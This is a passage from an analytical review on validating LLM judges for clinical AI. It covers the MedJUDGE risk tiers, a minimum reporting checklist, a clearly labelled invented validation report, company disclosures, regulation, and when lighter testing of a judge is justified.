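MedJUDGE goes beyond a reporting checklist by setting requirements that a judge must meet before use. These requirements depend on how directly the judge's verdicts can affect patients. In Tier A, errors affect only research or teaching. In Tier B, errors can affect care indirectly, and a human must verify the output before any clinical use. In Tier C, the verdict can directly influence a decision about a patient.

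The requirements fall into three groups, which Li and colleagues call validity, safety and accountability.

| Requirement | Tier A (low risk) | Tier B (moderate risk) | Tier C (high risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Grading literature summaries | Checking record summaries that clinicians also review | Medication safety alerts |
| **Validity:** judge's model family | Preferably different from the graded system's | Different | Panel from several families |
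| **Safety:** order, scale and length tests | Must pass | Must pass | Must pass |
| **Safety:** demographic bias, error severity, self-preference, stability over time, other specialties | Test where feasible | Test the critical ones before use | Test all, with an outside audit |
| **Safety:** highest error rate for the whole judging system | 30%, or disclose the rate | 10% | 5% |
| **Safety:** attempts to manipulate the judge | No test needed | Hidden instructions in the text | Full range of attacks |
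| **Accountability:** clinicians | Panel from one site | Specialists from several sites | Subspecialists from several institutions, with replication |
| **Accountability:** monitoring | Fixed version, logged dates | Recalibration every three months | Continuous, with sentinel cases |
| **Accountability:** documents | Short description of the model | Full validation evidence | Audit trail and early contact with regulators |

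The tiers are a sensible starting point, but benchmarks are hard to place in them. A judge that ranks summary-writing systems for a hospital's purchasing committee fits Tier B better than Tier A. It doesn't directly affect any patient's care, but its ranking could determine which system writes thousands of summaries. For the human check, clinicians would read a sample of summaries from the leading systems before the hospital buys one.

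#### Evidence and judgment

Research supports some of the requirements. Studies inside and outside healthcare have found that order and length can shift a judge's scores, so there is good reason to test for both. The rule about model families draws on a non-clinical study of more than 350 LLMs, which found that models often make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or architecture.

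The evidence is thinner for matching the grading method to the task. Li and colleagues recommend several cooperating agents for safety-critical tasks, based on one psychiatric assessment system that reached an ICC of 0.87 with two psychologists. Using several agents can also make it harder to meet their own 5% error limit for Tier C. If three judges work in sequence and err independently, each must be wrong on no more than 1.7% of outputs to keep the whole chain within that limit. In the surgical study by Collaco and colleagues, which found one of the closest matches between a judge and physicians, the judge disagreed with the physicians on 6.9% of exchanges.

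The numerical limits are mostly the team's judgment, including the pass marks for the order, scale and length tests, the three-month interval, and the rule that triggers a formal review when people override more than 15% of the judge's verdicts. The 30% error limit has a weak derivation. Physicians in HealthBench reached a macro F1 of up to 0.73 with one another, from which Li and colleagues infer that they disagreed about 27% of the time. But macro F1 doesn't convert into a disagreement rate in this way. In the earlier example, the judge that flagged nothing had a macro F1 of 0.47 despite 90% agreement. The limits for Tiers B and C are stricter versions of the 30% limit.

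An overall error limit also gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed overdose, so a safety check needs a separate limit for each type of error.

Li and colleagues are open about this. They call MedJUDGE a conceptual framework, and each requirement a hypothesis for others to test.

### A minimum report

A report can be useful with fewer than 44 items. The table below combines the checklists and MedJUDGE with the tests that matter most for clinical use. The last column covers uses where no patient's care can depend on the judge's verdict.

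| Item | What to state | Low-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Which outputs, languages and departments; who acts on the verdict; what the judge is not for | Keep |
| Acceptance limits | The results the judge must reach, and the date the team chose them | Can drop in exploratory work |
| Judge and settings | Exact version, dates of use, temperature, random seed, number of runs | Keep |
| Prompt and rubric | Full text, including examples and any reference material | Keep |
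| Test outputs | Source, dates, number of patients, how the team chose them, any overlap with cases used to write the prompt | Keep |
| Clinician panel | Number, specialty, experience and site; what they saw; how the team combined their ratings | Can be smaller, from one site |
| Human baseline | Clinicians' agreement with one another, on the same outputs and by the same method | Keep, on a sample |
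| Results by criterion | A suitable agreement statistic and the average signed difference, with intervals | Keep |
| Missed harmful errors | Errors flagged and missed at each level of harm, with omissions separate; false alarms | Can drop |
| Bias tests | Patient groups; self-preference if the judge grades related models | Can drop the patient groups |
| Robustness tests | Repeated runs, order, length, rating scale | Keep |
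| Failures | What the judge got wrong and why; replies without a usable verdict | Keep |
| Revalidation | Changes that trigger a new test; who checks, and how often | Can drop for a single study |

The low-risk column is based on how much time each item takes. Naming the model version takes one line and repeating a run takes a few minutes of computing, so leaving these out saves almost no time. Clinician ratings take much longer. If three physicians each read 400 summaries at ten minutes per summary, they spend 200 hours in total. A team grading literature summaries can reasonably avoid most of that work, but it still needs some human ratings to know whether the judge works.

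If a team skips an item, it should write "not tested" and explain why. Leaving the item out of the report would repeat the problem with the seven studies that didn't specify their experts.

The report should also state the judge's settings. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the temperature and random seed, but note that some providers no longer let users control basic settings. In that case, the team can write that the setting isn't available.

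The description of intended use should also list any other component that filters or ranks outputs before the judge receives them. Li and colleagues call such components hidden judges, and found no study that had audited them. If a safety filter removes the worst drafts first, a judge tested on unfiltered drafts will receive a different mix of errors in use than it did in testing.

Beyond this minimum, a high-risk use needs the outside audit and the replication at another institution described in MedJUDGE, as well as a trial in the setting where the judge will work. The larger review by Li and colleagues suggests a "silent" trial, in which the judge grades real cases as they arrive but clinicians don't see its verdicts. This shows how the judge performs with current patients and incomplete records before anyone depends on it. A further study is needed to show how clinicians would react to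 the verdicts.

### An invented example

The report below is invented, including the judge, the hospital and every result. The judge reads discharge summaries drafted by an AI system and flags those that may contain a harmful error. It also scores the summaries on three criteria from PDSQI-9, the rubric for LLM-written summaries that Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*.

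| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Decide which drafts physicians in general medicine read first. Physicians still read and sign every summary. Not for blocking drafts or comparing AI systems. Tier B. |
| Acceptance limit | The 95% interval for sensitivity to harmful errors must lie above 80%. Chosen on 1 July 2026. |
| Judge and settings | "Model J", version 2.1, used from 3 to 7 August 2026. Temperature 0; the provider offers no seed. One run per summary. |
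| Prompt and rubric | Full text in the appendix. The judge receives the patient's notes and the draft. |
| Test outputs | 400 English summaries for 400 patients, from May to July 2026, with extra patients whose medication had changed. No overlap with the cases used to write the prompt. |
| Clinician panel | Three general physicians from two hospitals, with 6 to 15 years of experience. Each rated all drafts alone, with the same notes and without the judge's verdicts. An error counts as harmful if at least two physicians consider it harmful. |
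| Human baseline | Average kappa on harmful errors: 0.57 between the judge and one physician, 0.68 between two physicians. |
| Results by criterion | Absolute-agreement ICC with the physicians' median. Accuracy: 0.66 (0.60 to 0.71), judge 0.3 points too high. Thoroughness: 0.58 (0.51 to 0.64), 0.1 too high. Synthesis: 0.41 (0.33 to 0.49), 0.6 too high. |
| Missed harmful errors | Flagged 51 of 60 drafts with harmful errors (85%, interval 74% to 92%), including 9 of 12 with life-threatening ones (75%, 47% to 91%). False alarms on 34 of 340 other drafts (10%, 7% to 14%). |
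| Bias tests | Changing the patient's sex in 60 cases moved the accuracy score by −0.02 points (−0.09 to 0.05). Ethnicity and recognition of biased summaries: not tested, for lack of clinician time. The judge and the drafting system come from different companies. |
| Robustness tests | 5% of flags changed on a second run, and 7% when the notes came in reverse order. Padding 50 drafts raised the thoroughness score by 0.2 points. Rating scale: not tested. |
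| Failures | Seven of the nine misses were omissions. In all three life-threatening misses, the draft left out a blood thinner. |
| Revalidation | After any change to the judge, the prompt or the drafting system; before use in another department or language; after new guidelines on blood thinners. 50 sentinel cases every month. |

This report is nearly complete, and it describes a judge that failed. The interval for sensitivity starts at 74%, below the 80% minimum the team chose in advance. The judge also agreed with individual physicians less than the physicians agreed with one another.

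A shorter report could make the same results look like a success. The counts in the table give a kappa of 0.64 between the judge and the panel's majority, which is usually labeled "substantial" agreement. A company could truthfully advertise substantial agreement with physicians on 400 real cases, and a hospital would have no way to discover the missing blood thinners.

A completed checklist therefore doesn't show that a judge is good. The online version of REFINE calculates how many items a study has completed, and this figure would be just as high if the judge missed half of all harmful errors. Similarly, MedJUDGE blocks the use of a Tier B judge if a critical bias is untested, but it sets no pass mark for the test, so a team could find demographic bias and still meet the requirement as written. A poorly reported judge may still work well, but a hospital can't know this without testing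 it again.

The team can also use the details in the invented report to decide what to do next. Because the worst misses all involved the same kind of omission, the team could add a simple program that compares the blood thinners in the notes with those in the draft. The team would then have to test the judge and the program together on new patients, since a fix designed around these three misses would almost certainly catch them.

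## Why commercial deployments often leave these tests out

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that sells clinical AI skips tests of its LLM judge or runs them and keeps the results private. Li and colleagues found only one system in production and four prototypes among the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review, and they interpret this as appropriate caution by institutions.

The count describes published research better than commercial use. Abridge, whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, says tens of thousands of clinicians use its products and LLM judges help it evaluate thousands of notes every day. Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) describe a note-writing tool that more than 540 clinicians have used at Included Health, a telehealth company. On mock visits, an LLM judge rated the tool's notes higher than experts' notes. The MedJUDGE team searched mainly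 databases of journals and conference papers, where companies have little reason to describe their internal checks.

When a test result is missing, the company may not have run the test, or may have run it without publishing the result. A hospital can ask to see an unpublished result, but if nobody has run the test, the hospital has to pay for it or persuade the company to run it. A company may also have published a result without the details readers need to check it.

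### What companies disclose

#### Abridge

Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026) describes how the company tests a new version of its note-writing model. LLM judges first check that the new notes are no worse than the old ones and look for invented or misattributed patient information. Abridge's clinical staff then review real examples, and outside auditors review hundreds more. Finally, the company releases the new version to gradually larger groups of users.

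Abridge says it validates its judges on clinicians' annotations before using them. Its overview doesn't name the judge models or give an agreement figure, but a separate company post on monitoring covers this validation, and Abridge's *The Science of AI Evaluation for Enterprise Healthcare* reviews its general approach. Abridge's *Context-Aware Clinical Intelligence Available to Every Clinician at Partner Health Systems* announces a dashboard that will show customers the kinds of results the company uses internally. The missing figures are therefore more likely to reflect a gap in public disclosure than a lack of validation.

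A result that Abridge did publish shows how much a single number can leave out. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes Abridge's language model that checks each claim in a draft note against the conversation. The model caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. The white paper also includes a useful severity scale that ranks a slightly wrong dose among the worst errors because it is harmful and hard to spot.

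Abridge reports 97% sensitivity but no false-alarm rate. If a note contains 50 claims, one of them unsupported, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the others, it would flag two or three correct claims per note. A second system decides whether to correct a flagged claim, delete it or dismiss the alarm, so a false alarm could remove a true statement from the note. Abridge also doesn't break the 97% down by severity, so the unsupported claims it missed could be trivial or dangerous. The comparison with GPT-4o may favour Abridge's model, because the company trained it on curated clinical examples and also built the benchmark.

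#### Epic

Epic, which makes electronic record systems, says that more than 75% of its health-system customers use generative AI. It also offers free, open-source software that hospitals can use to validate AI tools on their own patients. At release, the software did not cover generative models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 things to know about AI at Epic* reports that it has since gained a tool for assessing AI-generated patient summaries.

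Epic employees helped develop PDSQI-9, the rubric that Croxford and colleagues used to validate o3-mini as a judge of patient summaries. Their study is good public evidence for this kind of judge, but it would support Epic's own tool only if that tool used the same model and prompt on similar summaries.

#### Amazon and OpenAI

Amazon published far more about the jury in *PatientAgentBench*. Vatanparvar and colleagues name both judge models, release the rubrics and code, and report how closely the jury agreed with the clinicians.

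The main text reports no test for self-preference, although the two jury models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also among the ten models graded. They ranked first and second, averaging 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.20. If GPT-5.5 scored its own conversations just 0.05 points too high, its jury average would rise by 0.025, more than its 0.02-point lead over Sonnet. Amazon hid the models' names from the jury, but a judge can still favour a familiar style.

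Amazon already has the data for a basic check of self-preference. Each judge scored all 12,000 conversations, so the team could test, without extra clinician time, whether Opus rates itself more favourably, relative to GPT-5.5's ratings, than it rates the other models.

The team also used the jury's scores and explanations to revise an agent's instructions, which raised the agent's overall score by 0.21 points. Some of that gain may come from matching what the jury scores highly, so clinicians would need to confirm that the conversations became better for patients.

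OpenAI also published a substantial physician evaluation of its HealthBench judge.

#### A company that rejects LLM judges

John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models, argues against using LLM judges at all. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman (2025) objects that judges prefer their own output and that using one is circular, because someone has to evaluate the judge too. Kocaman also argues that if a model knew enough medicine to judge the answers, it would be better to have it do the task itself.

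The circularity is a good reason to validate a judge against clinicians. But a model that diagnoses poorly can still be a useful judge if it is given the specialists' diagnosis for comparison, as the South African jury was.

John Snow Labs instead had doctors compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The company wrote 500 new cases and set aside 100 to measure agreement among the doctors. The doctors preferred the company's small model to GPT-4o 45% to 92% more often on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. Blinding removes one source of bias, but the company still chose the tasks and the competing model, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

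#### The disclosures compared

The table lists what the documents discussed above report about each judge. "None reported" doesn't mean that the company ran no test.

| Company and judge | Agreement with clinicians | Human baseline | Bias tests of the judge | Robustness tests of the judge | Judge version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abridge, judges for releases and monitoring | Validated on clinicians' annotations, no figure in the overview | None reported | None reported | None reported | Not named |
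| Abridge, detector of unsupported claims | Caught 97% on an internal benchmark | None reported | None reported | None reported | In-house model, no version |
| Epic, tool for assessing summaries | No figure in the announcement | None reported | None reported | None reported | Not named |
| Amazon, *PatientAgentBench* jury | 79% to 93% within one point | 63% to 93% within one point | Model names hidden; no self-preference test in the main text | None reported in the main text | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
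| OpenAI, HealthBench judge | Macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.71 | Macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.73 | Outside researchers later found self-preference in HealthBench scoring | Not covered here | GPT-4.1 |

The fullest disclosures in the table come from public benchmarks, which companies release so that others can use them. Amazon states that the agents it tested were research configurations and not deployed products. A hospital therefore can't assume that a company with a well-documented benchmark has tested its product's judge equally well.

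### What the law and buyers require

Most of the rules regulate the clinical product and apply to the judge only indirectly. A judge that blocks messages before patients read them is part of the product, so any rule that covers the product also covers the judge. But the rules usually don't cover a judge that a company uses only in its own testing, unless the product is a medical device.

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical recommendation software from device regulation only if it advises health professionals, doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professionals independently review the basis for its advice. Software that gives patients treatment advice doesn't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026, including for some software that offers a single recommendation.

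If the product is a medical device, the maker also has to validate the software it uses in its quality system. The requirement comes from ISO 13485, an international standard that became part of the FDA's device rules in February 2026. An LLM judge used to decide whether a new version is good enough to release would probably count. The maker chooses the tests, however, so they may not include checks for self-preference or demographic bias.

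The FDA's guidance on planned changes describes a voluntary option for device makers, so Li and colleagues overstate it when they write that it mandates ongoing evaluation of adaptive AI. A maker can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, including the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. If an LLM judge runs those tests, the FDA has a reason to ask how well the judge works.

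They also write that the EU AI Act classifies medical AI and LLMs as high-risk, but that claim is too broad. Medical AI is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment. Being an LLM doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

The table gives the dates of the main rules and proposals. Several are under revision, so a hospital needs to check the current text before it signs a contract.

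| Rule or guidance | What it requires or recommends | Does it cover the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| US device law and the FDA's quality rules | Evidence of safety and a quality system for devices | Yes, if the judge is part of a device; probably, if a device maker relies on it for release |
| FDA guidance on planned changes, final version from December 2024 | A voluntary, pre-approved plan for changing an AI device | Only as a test method within the plan |
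| US health-IT certification rules, in effect since January 2025 | Makers of certified record systems must give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including tests of validity and fairness. The government proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025. | Mainly the product |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, documentation and human oversight for high-risk medical devices. The original start date was August 2027; the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move it to August 2028. | As part of the device, or where the device's evidence depends on it |
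| NHS England guidance on AI note-taking, April 2025 | Suppliers and hospitals must complete clinical safety assessments; tools that generate summaries will probably need registration as medical devices | Where the safety assessment depends on it |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance, September 2025 | Voluntary advice to US hospitals to validate AI tools locally and monitor them | No specific requirement for judges |

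The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and hospital group, also recommends LLM judges as a testing method. For discharge summaries, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* suggests having a judge split a reference summary into claims and compare them with the AI's summary. It also recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity for the facts the AI extracts. A hospital that follows this advice is running a judge itself and needs to validate it, even if the summary tool's vendor has validated its own judge.

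A hospital's contract can go beyond these rules. It could require the company to disclose the judge's version and agreement figures, give notice before replacing the judge, and share a sample of verdicts for the hospital's own clinicians to check.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

The cost of clinician review is the best-documented explanation. Light (2026) argues in *The Three-Tiered Trust Strategy* that even a one-time review can be expensive. Light, who works for the health-data company Zus Health, recommends having people annotate a small amount of data and using it to develop an LLM judge or jury. This saves money, but the team still needs separate annotated cases to test the judge.

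Cost explains small clinician panels better than it explains missing robustness tests, because running the judge twice or reversing the order of two notes takes almost no clinician time. Cost also doesn't explain why a company withholds an agreement figure it has already calculated. Abridge reports more than a thousand hours of physician annotation and validation for its error-detection and correction system, so at least one company has already paid for much of the expensive clinician work.

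Frequent releases may also lead companies to skip tests of the judge, though the link is only an inference. Abridge says its process compresses months of development and validation into weeks, and in December 2025 it released updates for several specialties. But frequent releases also make validation more worthwhile, because a company can use the same validated judge for many releases if the kind of output doesn't change much.

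Patient privacy explains why companies don't publish their test records, but not why they withhold the results, since an agreement figure for several hundred notes reveals nothing about any one patient. Companies can also run tests on records without names and other identifiers, as Abridge does. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a study funded by the record-system company Canvas Medical, used such records and did not need approval from an ethics board.

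Trade secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold a prompt or a model's design. Abridge calls its detector proprietary, but there is no direct evidence that any of these companies withholds validation results to protect trade secrets. Some companies publish their methods anyway. Nabla's *Evaluating medical note generation* includes the prompt the note-taking company used to have GPT-4 split notes into single facts. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to leave out statements about things "not discussed" or "not known". Readers can therefore see, as they couldn't from an accuracy figure, that the check would skip a note's false statement that the patient's allergies were not discussed.

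The explanation that companies skip these tests to limit their liability is entirely inference. If a company records that its judge misses 15% of harmful errors and keeps using it unchanged, a patient's lawyer could use that record in court. But a lawyer could also criticise a company for never measuring the miss rate, so it isn't clear that skipping the test reduces the company's risk. In their review, Li and colleagues found no study that addressed liability.

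The evidence on whether buyers ask for tests is mixed. According to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), 70% to 80% of AI deployments in US hospitals arrive as features that are switched on by default. If so, hospitals often have no purchase negotiation in which to ask for evidence. Idem Labs argues for outside evaluation of AI products and may have a commercial interest in it, so this figure needs independent support. Review committees may also lack the time. Abridge, introducing an interview with a senior physician at UW Health, a US hospital system, says that committees that used to review two or three AI models a year now sometimes see hundreds a month. But UW Health ran a randomised trial of AI documentation, far more than most buyers could demand from a supplier.

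None of the rules above requires every company to disclose how it validated its judge. Companies can therefore legally withhold their results, but this doesn't explain why one with good results would do so. The most likely explanation is that limited clinician time restricts the tests that need a lot of it, while weak demand and the lack of a general duty to publish give companies little reason to run or publish the others. The part about companies' incentives is an inference, because none of them states it as a reason.

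### When a judge needs less proof

Companies have a good argument for lighter testing in some uses where the judge doesn't have to certify that a product is safe. A judge that compares two versions of a product only needs to get the difference between them right, even if both scores are off. A judge that picks cases for clinicians to read only needs to find more errors than a random sample would.

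#### A biased but stable judge

A judge that scores every note half a point too high still measures the difference between two versions correctly, but it could pass both when both should fail. The measured difference is correct only if the bias is the same for both versions, which repeated runs can't establish.

Even when the judge makes errors at the same rate for both versions, it can make a dangerous release look harmless. Suppose 4% of the old version's notes and 6% of the new version's notes contain a harmful error. The judge flags 45% of the notes with harmful errors and 5% of the others. The share of notes it flags is

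old version: 0.04 × 0.45 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 6.6%

new version: 0.06 × 0.45 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 7.4%.

The true rate of harmful errors rises by 2 percentage points, but the rate measured with the judge rises by only 0.8 points. If the company allows an increase of up to 1 point, the new version passes. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, here 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. If a judge flagged notes at random, the measured difference would be zero apart from chance, and any release could pass.

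A company that tests whether a new version is "no worse" therefore has to know how sensitive its judge is. If clinicians have labelled enough notes, the company can correct both rates with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For this use, the judge's average score may not need to match the clinicians' closely.

#### A release that changes the style

The argument for lighter testing is weakest when a release changes how the notes are written, because even an unchanged bias in the judge can then raise only the new version's scores. Suppose the new notes are slightly less accurate, which should lower their score by 0.1 points, but the judge's bias toward shorter sentences raises it by 0.3. The score therefore rises by 0.2 even though the notes got worse.

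Abridge's releases include changes of this kind. In some specialties, an update reduced redundant language such as "history of" in one section of the note from 46.8% to 2.5%. The company presents this as an improvement, and it may well be one, but the phrase can also carry clinical information. "History of breast cancer" suggests the cancer is in the past, while "breast cancer" could mean the patient has it now. A judge that rewards concise writing might score the shorter note higher whether the deletion is harmless or misleading.

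The company can also use the rewording test for self-preference here, by rewriting a sample of old notes in the new style. If the rewritten notes score 0.3 points higher than the originals, the company should not interpret a 0.2-point gain from the new release as better quality.

Abridge doesn't rely on its judges alone for these decisions. Clinicians and outside auditors review examples, and the company tests versions on randomised groups of users, comparing their star ratings and edits. These safeguards are substantial but have limits. Users may give better ratings to notes that read well, and they can correct only the errors they notice.

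#### Choosing cases for clinicians to read

The case for lighter testing is strongest when the judge only decides which outputs clinicians read first. Suppose 40 of 1,000 notes contain a harmful error and clinicians have time to read 100. A random sample of 100 would contain about four of the errors. If the 100 notes the judge selects contain 20 errors, the clinicians find five times as many, even though the judge misses half of the errors. The company mainly needs to show that the selected notes contain more errors than a random sample.

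Clinicians should still review a random sample of notes, especially if the company uses their feedback to improve the judge. *How we built Scribe*, from the mental health company Headway, describes this kind of feedback process. Clinical reviewers record their own verdicts beside the judge's, and the company compares the current judge with these labels before improving it. Problematic cases go into the queue for review. If the company uses the judge's own flags to select those cases, reviewers will rarely see the problems the judge misses.

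A judge that selects cases for review also needs stronger evidence behind it when the company uses its flags to support a claim about safety. Abridge's *How We Evaluate Clinical Decision Support for Enterprise Readiness* (2026) reports that a tool that answers clinicians' questions scored 99.5% on more than 1,000 safety cases. Clinicians review the flagged cases by hand, but Abridge doesn't explain whether a person or an LLM does the flagging. In 1,000 cases, a score of 99.5% would mean five unsafe answers. If an LLM judge had selected the cases for review and caught only half of the unsafe answers, the true number would be ten. A separate clinical evaluation of the tool uses over 1,000 physician-written rubrics, but it measures whether answers contain relevant clinical content, not what share of unsafe answers the flagging catches.

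Abridge says that clinicians review every note before it enters the patient's record, which limits the harm when the judge misses an error. If a hospital dropped that review for notes the judge had passed, any errors the judge missed would enter the record, so the hospital would need to know how many harmful errors the judge misses. The same problem arises if clinicians start to read unflagged notes less carefully.
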